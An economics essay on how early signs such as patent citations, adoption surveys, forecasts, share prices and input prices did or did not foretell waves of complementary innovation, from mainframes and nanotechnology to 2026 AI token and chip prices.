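The best evidence on this delay comes from companies' replacement of mainframes, the large central computers that ran their shared systems, with client/server computing. In the new arrangement, a personal computer on each desk handled the screens and simple analysis, while more powerful machines called servers kept the shared data. Mainframe systems were hard to use and change, and in the late 1980s technologists expected companies to switch quickly.

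Bresnahan and Greenstein tested that forecast with annual surveys by a research firm, Computer Intelligence Infocorp. They followed 12,545 establishments that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of all large-scale computer users in the United States. Their counts give these cumulative shares:

| By the end of | Had added servers | Had retired the last mainframe |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 20% | 0% |
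| 1990 | 33% | 2% |
| 1991 | 41% | 4% |
| 1992 | 48% | 7% |
| 1993 | 54% | 11% |
| 1994 | 60% | 15% |

Sites that dropped out of the survey count as not having switched, which lowers the figures in both columns. The server column also includes every new workstation or minicomputer under the computing department's control. A stricter definition, based on the software each machine ran, reduces the 1994 figure from 60 to 42 per cent. Under either definition, many more sites had started switching than had finished. Total mainframe capacity was still growing in 1994, though more slowly than before.

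Sites with the most complicated systems moved last, as expected if the cost of co-invention set the pace. If firms had moved when the benefits were greatest, these sites would have led, because they suffered most from the old arrangement. A site with a quarter of its software devoted to scientific calculation began about 13 per cent sooner than an otherwise similar site with basic system software in its place. The gap between a scientific site and one that ran standard business packages, or had written its own complex systems, was more than 25 per cent.

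Industries followed the same pattern. About 20 per cent of establishments were in industries that moved early, such as oil and gas, chemicals and instruments, where most computer users were engineers or scientists. Another 35 per cent were in the middle. The slowest 45 per cent included banks, insurers, and state and local governments, whose office staff could not work without the existing system. Bresnahan and Greenstein think these late movers had the most to gain in the long run. Because they went last, the early movers' experience was of limited use to them.

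Many people at the time blamed the slow replacement of mainframes on IBM, which supposedly locked customers into its own products, or on companies' own computing departments, which might have resisted change to protect their expertise. Sites that relied on their mainframe maker's software did start later, but they were no slower to remove the last mainframe. The slowest sites to finish depended on programs that ran on only one make of mainframe and came from independent firms, which were often too small to find rewriting them worthwhile. Where systems were complex, sites that wrote a larger share of their own software also started later, by 10 to 15 per cent for a typical difference in that share. They finished no later, though, so their computing departments were probably rewriting programs rather than obstructing the change.

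These results cover hardware dates, and the cost of co-invention is inferred from the kinds of software each site used. The sample also leaves out establishments that never had a mainframe and went straight to networks. They had no old system to replace and probably moved faster.

### Computers, decision rights and skills

Researchers need data on individual firms to tell whether reorganising made computers more productive. In an invented example, output per worker is 100 in a firm that has neither bought computers nor reorganised, 102 in one that has only bought computers, 99 in one that has only reorganised, and 112 in one that has done both. The separate effects add up to a gain of 1, but making both changes gains 12, and the extra 11 measures the complementarity. A manager who tried either change alone would have concluded that it was hardly worthwhile.

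If computers and reorganisation are complements, firms that have already reorganised should also buy more computers at the same prices, because they get more out of each one.

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) found in firm-level data that computers went with broader jobs for line workers, decisions made lower in the hierarchy and more use of self-managing teams. Computers and this kind of workplace both went with more skilled staff. The managers surveyed believed that computing raised the skills their firms needed and gave workers more autonomy. The version published in 2002 found that computers increased the demand for skilled labour more in firms that had made these organisational changes.

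Well-run firms may simply do all of these things, which would produce some of the same correlations even if none of the changes made the others more valuable. This explanation fits the pattern in purchases somewhat better than the productivity result, because good management should also help firms with few computers.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures, because statisticians do not count most of the staff time spent on it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this distortion, with measured productivity first falling below its true path and later rising above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

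In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around a new computer system. Their effort creates 20 units of intangible capital, which comes into use in year 3 and yields 30 per cent a year, or 6 extra units of goods.

| Year | Goods made | Unrecorded investment | Unrecorded capital services | Official productivity | Corrected productivity |
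|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Official productivity divides goods by workers. In years 1 and 2 it omits an output, the ten units of reorganisation, so the firm seems to have become 10 per cent less efficient. In year 3 it omits an input, the services of the firm's intangible capital. The firm uses 100 units of labour and 6 units of these services to make 106 units of goods, so corrected productivity is 106 ÷ 106, or 1.00, but the official figure rises by 18 per cent. The example leaves out technical progress so that every movement in the official column is an error. In a real economy, the official figure would reflect both technical progress and these errors.

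In a growing economy, some firms are investing while others are already collecting the returns. Official figures understate growth while unrecorded investment is rising quickly, and overstate it once the services of the accumulated capital are growing faster than that investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data and estimated that, counting the intangibles that went with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. The official figures had therefore understated growth over the whole period, although they had overstated it at times. Nobody observes these intangibles directly, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how much of them accompanied each dollar of recorded spending.

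The J-curve makes weak productivity an ambiguous early sign. In the 1980s, firms bought computers while measured productivity growth stayed low. This could have been the bottom of the J-curve, or the computers may not have worked very well. Only a measure of the hidden investment could have shown which explanation was right.

### Software in the patent record

The patent evidence for software looks strong in hindsight. From about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999, Hall and Trajtenberg examined the 780 most cited, each with more than three times as many citations as a patent at the 99th percentile. They then kept those that ranked in the top fifth of this group on the generality index, the generality of the patents that cited them, and growth in their own patent class over the next five years.

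Twenty patents survived, and eighteen of them concerned information and communication technology. Seven covered windows-based software and object-oriented software, which is built from self-contained, reusable parts. Four covered internet commerce and communication. The others included three for audio and video, two for handheld computers, and only one for making semiconductors. The remaining two patents, both from 1970, were for absorbable surgical sutures and a process used in papermaking and waste treatment. By this measure, the most general inventions of the period were ways for people to use networked computers, and few concerned the hardware itself.

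The result depended largely on combining the tests. Chemical patents ranked highest on generality alone, and the fields that ranked highest on citation delay were mostly older ones such as packaging.

This evidence was not available in time, because the generality index depends on citations that take years to accumulate. Suppose a software patent eventually receives twelve citations, six from computing, three from banking, two from retailing and one from medicine. Its corrected index is 0.71. After three years it might have only five, four from computing and one from banking, which gives 0.40. The usual correction allows for the small number of citations, but not for the order in which fields adopt a technology. If an invention's own field cites it first, a young patent will look narrow however widely industry later uses it. Missing citations also caused the spurious fall in average generality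 after 1993, in the same years that the productivity revival began.

Some patents gain recognition only many years after they are filed. Siemens applied for a patent on computer architecture in 1976 that received almost no citations before it expired in 1994 and more than 200 afterwards. An inventor named Freeny applied for a patent in 1983 that became a well-known internet-commerce patent, and its owner later asserted it against Microsoft and Apple. Hall and Trajtenberg doubt that Freeny had internet commerce in mind.

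Growth in patent classes can be measured without citation data. Information and data processing dominated the fastest-growing classes in all three periods studied, 1975–83, 1984–92 and 1993–99. An observer could have seen this growth by the mid-1980s, although the Patent Office later redrew many classes and some firms were patenting for bargaining power.

### What an observer could have counted

Packaged software was the easiest sign of reorganisation to count, because sellers named their products and the annual surveys listed them. In 1989 half of the sites in Bresnahan and Greenstein's sample had written fewer than a tenth of their important mainframe programs themselves, and a third had written none. Buying packaged programs as an intermediate good spared each firm part of its co-invention. A count of the programs available for the new networks would have been more informative. In 1990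 the trade press predicted rapid growth in these products, but there were few at first, and even basic programming tools were hard to obtain.

Job titles were a worse guide. Companies created posts for systems analysts, who worked between the business and its programmers, and later for chief information officers. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe these posts as repeated attempts to improve relations between computing departments and the rest of the firm, none of which made co-invention easy. Growth in consulting sales was also an unreliable sign, because consultants and systems integrators already had a substantial mainframe business by the end of the 1980s, and firms could have been hiring them to improve the old systems.

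With 1995 as the start of the wave, the dates are:

| Sign | Date | Years before 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide computing becomes cost-effective | 1950s–60s | about 30–40 |
| Data processing leads growth in patent classes | by 1983 | 12 |
| Half of large sites write under a tenth of their key programs | 1989 | 6 |
| A fifth of large sites have added servers | 1989 | 6 |
| Three-fifths have added servers | 1994 | 1 |
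| Citations identify internet and object-oriented software | 2004 | none |

The date for packaged software is the year Bresnahan and Greenstein measured its share, which may have been as high some years earlier. The server dates are firmer because the counts include only capacity added after December 1988. Even so, these counts did not make the timing obvious. In July 1996, about a year after the revival began, Bresnahan told Stanford News that firms would take even longer to find the best uses of computers than they had taken with electric motors, because office work varies more between organisations than factory work does.

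## When the signs misled: nanotechnology, nuclear power and stock-market booms

Nanotechnology is a good test of how the early signs behave when no wave of complementary innovations follows, because economists applied their patent measures to it while it was still new. It involves work with matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. Mihail Roco, an official at the US National Science Foundation, proposed a national programme to the White House in 1999, and President Clinton announced it the next year. According to Roco's *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023), about 80 countries had nanotechnology activities by 2005.

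### Patents that many fields cited

*Assessing the nature of nanotechnology* (Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham, 2007) made the first comparison. It used keywords to find nanotechnology patents from 1990–93, between 287 and 411 a year, and compared their generality index with those of drug and computer patents. Nanotechnology scored well above drugs. The paper reported that it also scored higher than computing on every reading, but with US patent classes, computing was ahead in 1992 (0.612 against 0.596) and very slightly ahead in 1993. With international classes, nanotechnology scored about 0.6 each year and computing little more than 0.4. Much of nanotechnology's apparent lead therefore came from the choice of classification.

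They had a reason to take such young patents seriously, since at least one successful general-purpose technology had looked general early on. Computing patents from 1975–79 scored between 0.63 and 0.68, against 0.49 for all patents. They also warned that the index may favour fields close to science, such as chemicals, whatever their effect on the economy.

Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, ran a larger test on American patents from 1975 to 2006. Nobody agreed on what counted as a nanotechnology patent, so they used three definitions:

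- **The US Patent Office's experimental class**, which its examiners had assigned to 4,216 patents.
- **A keyword search** developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which found 9,707.
- **The European Patent Office's experimental class.** The researchers looked up the American patents on the same inventions and found 10,148.

The definitions barely overlapped. From the counts in the paper, about 20,000 patents met at least one of them and only 576 met all three. Yet all three gave similar average scores on the generality index:

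| Patents granted | All patents | Information technology | Software only | Nanotechnology, US class | Nanotechnology, keywords | Nanotechnology, European class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–90 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1991–95 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 1996–2000 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main finding is that nanotechnology patents were significantly more general than information technology patents, a broad group that includes communications and hardware. But they were about as general as software patents until 1995, and less general afterwards.

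The index can also be high when the effect is small, because it measures how evenly citations are spread across fields, not how many there are. A patent with 100 citations split 20 and 80 between two fields scores 0.32, and so does one with 200 citations split 40 and 160. To measure volume, Graham and Iacopetta calculated the share of new patents in each of 424 patent classes that cited at least one nanotechnology patent. In the class at the 99th percentile, that share rose from under 2 per cent in the early 1990s to about 9 per cent in 2002–05. The equivalent figure was about 25 per cent for combustion engines, which served mainly the car industry, and about 80 per cent for information technology.

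On those trends, nanotechnology would have caught up with the combustion engine in a little over a decade and with information technology in more than half a century. Many fields were using it, but most used it very little. Graham and Iacopetta thought its spread might speed up and expected that, if it continued, the results would soon show in productivity and investment figures. The journal version, Graham and Iacopetta (2014), reached the same favourable conclusion with data that still ended in 2006.

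Simple patent counts looked promising for much longer. Roco reports that international nanotechnology patent applications grew by about 19 per cent a year between 2000 and 2020, compared with 13 per cent for digital technologies and 3.4 per cent for all fields.

### The $2.6 trillion forecast

In 2004 the consultancy Lux Research forecast that sales of products containing new nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15 per cent of global manufacturing output. *Nanotech Frontiers*, an article in the trade magazine *Assembly*, noted that this would approach the combined size of the information technology and telecommunications industries. The forecast also appears in a document held by the US Senate Commerce Committee.

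The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) gives Lux's estimate that sales of products incorporating nanotechnology were less than $13 billion in 2004, so Lux's forecast for 2014 required growth of about 70 per cent a year for ten years. Lux expected only $13 billion of the 2014 total to come from basic materials such as carbon nanotubes. The other 99.5 per cent was the value of the cars, telephones, drugs and other goods that would contain them.

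Whether the forecast came true depends on which sales count as nanotechnology. Roco puts worldwide revenue at $1.19 trillion in 2013 and $3 trillion in 2020, which implies that 2014 revenue was roughly half of Lux's figure. His total covers the full value of products that need nanotechnology to be competitive, including about $350 billion of computer chips in 2020. Chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades, and under this definition their sales became nanotechnology sales once the circuit features were smaller than 100 nanometres.

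Narrower counts give far smaller numbers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* draws on the 2017 Economic Census, in which just over 3,700 American nanotechnology companies reported $42 billion in revenue. That total is too low, because a chipmaker could list itself under semiconductors instead. A market report described by the news site Nanowerk (2010) projected worldwide sales of $26 billion in 2015, less than a hundredth of an earlier forecast of $2.95 trillion. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* pointed out that, on the broad definition, most companies in many industries would soon count as nanotechnology companies. Sales measured that way will rise even if nobody invents anything new with the technology, so they are useless as an early sign.

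Governments became less enthusiastic about nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) reports that several countries, including the United Kingdom, appeared to have ended their central programmes, and that public research spending worldwide fell from $8.3 billion in 2010 to $7.5 billion in 2012. A later edition shows that American federal funding in 2016 was 25 per cent below its 2010 peak.

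In *The long view of nanotechnology development*, Roco (2011) expected nanotechnology to be turning into a general-purpose technology by 2020. It has become useful in chips, catalysts and medicines, including the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. But the American productivity revival ended around 2004, and there was no similar revival in the decade that Lux's forecast covered. Nanotechnology is therefore best classed as a false alarm so far, though this could still change, since steam's lead times ran to 80 years.

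### Nuclear power's promised price

Nuclear power is a test of whether the price of an input is a reliable early sign of complementary innovations. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He may have had fusion in mind, but people came to associate the phrase with the fission reactors that utilities later bought. The optimism had a physical basis, since a little uranium replaces trainloads of coal.

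Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the station. Suppose a station costs $1,000 for each kilowatt of capacity, interest and depreciation come to 10 per cent of that a year, and the station runs 60 per cent of the time. Each kilowatt of capacity then produces 5,256 kilowatt-hours a year, and construction alone adds 1.9 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. If construction costs $3,000 instead, it adds 5.7 cents. Free fuel would not change either number, and customers would still have to pay for the wires.

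In 1986 the US Energy Information Administration published a comparison of estimated and actual construction costs for 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. After adjustment for inflation, the reactors cost on average about three times their owners' first estimates. The ratio rose from about two for reactors begun in 1966–67 to nearly four for those begun in 1974–75. Later safety rules and long delays explain part of the increase. Still, costs rose as the industry gained experience, whereas in computing they fell with experience.

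An observer in the 1960s should have asked whether the falling price of nuclear power was based on recorded costs or on sellers' promises. The Cornish duty reports gave measurements from working engines. The best evidence for cheap nuclear power was the fixed-price contracts under which General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete stations to utilities. The manufacturers lost heavily on these contracts, so the prices reflected the costs they hoped to achieve. Large reactors took many years to build, so recorded costs became available too late to help. Utilities had begun building about half of the 75 reactors by the end of 1969, when very few large stations had been finished.

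A second reason for doubt, present from the start, was that a reactor produces the same electricity as a coal-fired station, so a factory or household connected to it could do nothing new. The microprocessor and the small electric motor gave other industries a component to invent with, while nuclear power offered them only the prospect of cheaper electricity. If the price had fallen as far as Strauss hoped, nuclear power might have extended the wave of inventions around electricity. The technology works, and France, which built a standardised series of reactors, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Nuclear power disappointed as a source of complementary innovations because of its price and because it gave users no new product to build on.

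### Booms in share prices

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) explains why share-price booms are a poor early sign, even if every investor is rational.

In their model, a new technology appears and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower the output that the economy gets from its capital. A few small firms try it, and everyone learns from their results. The whole economy then converts if the estimated gain is large enough to justify a costly and irreversible change. The required gain is

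−ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²,

where κ is the share of capital lost in converting, γ measures dislike of risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A grows with the number of years left to use the technology. With illustrative values of κ = 0.1, γ = 4 and A = 17, which corresponds to about twenty years, an uncertainty of one percentage point calls for an expected gain of 0.9 points a year. Doubling the uncertainty raises the requirement to 1.6 points. A technology can therefore look good on average and still stay small.

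Share prices rise and fall as a new technology spreads because the risk changes. At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few small firms, and investors can spread that risk across many holdings. Once the economy is likely to adopt it, a failure would hurt everybody, so investors demand a higher return. Suppose they expect a new company to pay out $100 in ten years and require a return of 4 per cent a year. The share is worth $68. Good results raise the expected payment to $130 and the required return to 5 per cent, and the share rises to $80. Later the expected payment reaches $150, but investors now require 10 per cent, and the share drops to $58 even though the news about the technology was good throughout.

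Investors in the model never expect this fall, and on average they earn a fair return for the risk they take. The pattern appears only in hindsight, among the technologies that succeeded, so the booms are "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante".

Pastor and Veronesi test the model on American railways before the Civil War and on the internet. Between 1997 and 2002, NASDAQ shares, which they use to represent the new economy, became twice as sensitive to movements of the whole market and three times as volatile. Railway shares also became much more sensitive to the market during the 1850s, and in 1857 they fell further than other shares. Both results fit the model's predictions. But railways and the internet both succeeded, so the test has the same selection problem that Pastor and Veronesi identify in other historians' work. The changes also came late, as NASDAQ's sensitivity to the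 market began to rise two years after the productivity revival began in 1995.

Two other booms that Pastor and Veronesi mention, from accounts by the economist Burton Malkiel, show that a rise in share prices reveals little about how a technology will turn out. Shares soared and then slumped in both. Investors who bought electronics shares in the "tronics" boom of the early 1960s were right that electronics would be important, but Intel's first microprocessor was about ten years away and the productivity revival more than thirty. After the biotechnology boom of the early 1980s, most of the companies' shares had lost three-quarters of their value by the late 1980s. Biotechnology went on to produce important drugs, but it stayed mostly within medicine and farming, so the boom was a false sign of a general-purpose technology. The stock-market collapse of 1973–74, which some economists attribute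 to computing, is just as hard to interpret.

### Forecasting patents from other patents

Citations between fields show which fields supply ideas to others, and several researchers have asked whether these citations can predict where people will invent next. The largest study, a Finnish one by Koutroumpis and colleagues, covers 90 million patents from 1920 to 2014 but relies on results up to 2000. From about 1970, patents combining instruments with electrical engineering began to receive more citations from other sectors, while those combining instruments with mechanical engineering received fewer.

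Patents for analysing biological materials looked like a newcomer as they gained influence from the 1980s, but the most cited ones also belonged to digital communications or data processing, so computing was probably responsible for their rise. The study made no testable forecast, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no robust method for predicting new patents.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, came closer to a forecast. Using 1.8 million American patents, they measured from 1975–94 citations how strongly each field drew on every other, and after how many years. They held these measurements fixed and combined them with the previous ten years of patenting in the fields that each field drew on, to predict its patents in 1995–2004. Across 36 broad fields, the predictions explained 55 per cent of the variation in the number of patents.

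Much of that accuracy comes from size, because large fields tend to stay large. When the researchers looked only at changes within each field, the figure fell to 14 per cent. The forecast horizon was also shorter than it seems, because the prediction for 2004 used patents filed as late as 2003. The researchers fitted the relationship to the same years it was meant to explain, and their results depended on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the sample.

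In 1975–84, the patent category for nuclear technology and X-rays was producing patents at about the same rate as chemical coatings. Nuclear and X-ray inventors drew about a quarter of their outside ideas from electrical measuring and testing, where patenting then grew slowly. Coatings depended to a similar degree on a chemical field that grew much faster. After 1995, coatings patents grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray patents. The slowdown in electrical measuring and testing was visible before 1995, but it came too late to warn utilities in the 1960s, and the nuclear and X-ray category covers much more than reactors.

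*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) provides a stricter test. It fits a model to patents from 1947 to 2002, then forecasts every year from 2003 to 2017 for about 650 fields. In the model, a field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing. In the paper's example with two fields, research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one and 5 per cent in the other. Their knowledge would grow at those same rates if neither used the other's ideas, but at 2.75 and 4.25 per cent if each drew half its ideas from the other.

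The network model's error, as a percentage of the actual number of patents, was on average about 20 percentage points smaller than that of a standard statistical model that extended each field's own past. The network model did better in 63 per cent of fields. It was statistically significantly better in 41 per cent and significantly worse in 18 per cent. If the forecasters had known how neighbouring fields would grow, the average reduction in error would have been 28 points.

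This is real forecasting skill over as much as fifteen years, but of limited use for spotting a general-purpose technology. Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields from the latest classification, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the emergence of breakthroughs. A forecaster in 2002 would not have had that list. The forecasts are also of patents, which can multiply for twenty years without a matching rise in productivity, as they did in nanotechnology.

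### How a low base rate weakens a good sign

An illustrative calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a sign's value depends on how often technologies succeed at all. Let W stand for a complementary wave and S for the sign. Then

P(W given S) = P(S given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(S given W) × P(W) + P(S given no W) × P(no W)].

Suppose the sign appears before 90 per cent of waves and in only 15 per cent of the technologies that disappoint. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 promising technologies lead to a wave. The sign will appear in 18 of those 20 and in 147 of the other 980. Of the 165 technologies that show it, 18 succeed, or 11 per cent. The same sign gives very different answers as the base rate, the share of technologies that succeed, changes:

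| Share of technologies that lead to a wave | Probability of a wave once the sign appears |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 3% |

All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate, which depends heavily on which technologies count as promising. At a base rate of 2 per cent, a sign that appears before 90 per cent of waves would have to appear in fewer than about 1.8 per cent of disappointments to make a wave more likely than not. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms are that rare, a historian would have to examine about 160 disappointing technologies and find none.

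Combining signs helps if they are independent. At the 2 per cent base rate, a second, independent sign as good as the first would raise the probability of a wave from 11 to 42 per cent. But patents, public budgets and investors' money often respond to the same enthusiasm. If the second sign appears in 95 per cent of the waves that showed the first, and in 70 per cent of the disappointments that did, the probability rises only to 14 per cent.

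## AI now: the prices of model use, chips and electricity

AI companies already sell the use of their models at a low price, which the builders of nuclear stations only promised. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let other firms use their language models over the internet and charge them by the token. Output tokens, the text a model writes, cost several times as much as input tokens, the text it reads.

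Four prices affect whether other industries will find it worth inventing with AI: those of a token from a model of fixed ability, a token from the best current model, an hour's rental of an AI chip, and the electricity and grid connection a data centre needs. They did not move together in 2026.

### A token from a model of fixed ability

How fast this price has fallen depends on how an index treats new models. Suppose that in January a weak model costs $1 per million tokens and a strong one costs $10. By July neither price has changed, but a new model as good as the strong one costs $2, and an even better one costs $10. An index that follows each model's price shows no change, but the lowest price of a model as good as the strong one has fallen by 80 per cent. A hedonic index, like the one Chow built for computer prices, falls by about 40 per cent if the three levels of ability are evenly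 spaced.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied the first and third methods to 21,024 list prices, using benchmark scores (results on standard tests) to place each model on a single scale of ability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the hedonic index fell by about 40 per cent a year, but the prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 per cent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

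The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. Zhu suspected that some models had seen the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated fall to 29 per cent. Other ways of handling errors in the scores produced estimates as high as 59 per cent.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices for model use fell by about 70 per cent a year, and attributes the fall to new models rather than price cuts. The estimate is based on weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers.

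Other researchers measure the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, counting the tokens each model uses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates a thirteenfold fall. Roodman and Bye calculate that OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. An older series from their research group, Epoch AI, showed prices falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen.

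| Series | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | Models already on sale | Jan 2025–July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models, at constant ability | Jan 2025–July 2026 | 40% (29–59%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenRouter models, at constant ability | 2024–26 | about 70% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a score | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 80–90% |
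| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | since 2023 | 92% |

The fastest price declines apply to buyers who need a fixed ability and will switch to whichever model offers it most cheaply, and mainly to new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first but 32 per cent two years later, perhaps because a company can charge a premium only until rivals catch up. Zhang and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since a leading model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks. Even Zhu's lowest estimate of the price decline is about as fast as the fall in computer prices in the late 1990s.

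### A token from the best current model

The price of the best model has not followed a steady trend. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to the news site Forkast. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, the same as Anthropic's competing model. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks model prices, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40, a fifth less than their predecessors.

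List prices per token can also hide changes in how much text each token covers. Forkast notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 divides text into about 30 per cent more tokens than the earlier Opus 4.6. At an unchanged price per token, the same text would cost about 30 per cent more to process.

The average price across all models depends heavily on which models people use, because *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the volume-weighted average price fell by 39 per cent in one month while spending rose by 8 per cent. A shift towards cheaper models would lower that average even if no seller cut a price.

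Using the best models to their full ability has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. On one science benchmark, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that such gains carry a lasting cost because users pay for the extra computing every time. Epoch AI replied that this cost may be short-lived, since the price of reaching any given ability falls quickly.

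### An agent's bill

The cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by their price. In an example from the technology site Gizmodo, Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 10 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens cost (10 × $10) + (5 × $50) = $350.

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, typically rereads the record of its work at each step, so the number of tokens it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.05 million tokens over 20 steps. Over 60 steps it reads 9.15 million, almost nine times as many.

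Sellers charge much less for text that the model has just read and kept in a cache. OpenAI cut this cached price from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At the two models' list prices, and ignoring any charge for storing the text, the bills are:

| | 20 steps, GPT-6 Astra | 20 steps, GPT-6.2 Astra | 60 steps, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.00 | $0.80 | $2.40 |
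| Reused input | $0.95 | $0.38 | $3.54 |
| Output | $1.00 | $0.80 | $2.40 |
| Total | $2.95 | $1.98 | $8.34 |

The original task costs a third less with the new model. But a firm that responds by giving the model a task three times as long pays 2.8 times as much as before, even though every token price has fallen.

Researchers measure different things, so they disagree about whether the cost of finished work has fallen. Zhu could not establish whether the cost per completed task had fallen or risen. The analysis used token counts taken once, in the summer of 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the full Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Zhu's result therefore does not contradict the thirteenfold figure, but it leaves the fall in the cost of everyday work less certain than the fall in the cost of answering test questions.

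### Comparing the bill with a person's wages

A firm that already pays someone to do a task will compare that cost with the cost of a correct result from the agent:

cost per finished task = (token bill + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

Suppose the 60-step task takes a person three hours at $60 an hour, or $180. The agent succeeds half the time, and someone spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $20. Each finished task then costs ($8.34 for tokens + $20 for checking) ÷ 0.5, or about $57, just under a third of the human cost. Halving the token bill would reduce this to $48, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent would reduce it to $35. Once tokens are a small part of the total, cheaper tokens do less to spread this use than better models or quicker checking.

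A reader of Roodman and Bye's article made a similar objection, expecting the cost of work in production, including retries and human approval, to fall much more slowly than thirteenfold a year. Much office work still needs checking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

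Wages are a poor guide to uses of AI that nobody would pay a person for. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the examples of reading every scientific paper on a topic and checking every contract. Suppose a company has 100,000 old contracts of 10,000 tokens each, and would gain $5,000 from searching them for one troublesome clause. Lawyers spending 15 minutes on each contract would cost $1.5 million. GPT-4, at its original price of $30 per million input tokens, would have cost $30,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 per million in February 2025 and rates it above GPT-4 on most benchmarks. At that price, the search would cost $100. The search becomes worthwhile because the price of a given level of ability has fallen, regardless of the price of the best model.

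### Chips to buy and chips to rent

Language models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 GPU from 2007, which could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 one from 2024 that could do 15.1 trillion. The price of computing power fell from about $1,163 to $20 per trillion calculations a second. This is a compound fall of 21 per cent a year for 17 years, close to the long-run rate for computers. Baily and colleagues report it as 24 per cent a year, which is a logarithmic rate.

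Chip rents are a better measure of current scarcity because they respond quickly to demand, but they too depend on how the index is built. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, 29 per cent higher. Advertised rates leave out negotiated discounts, and a small sample can shift when a few listings change.

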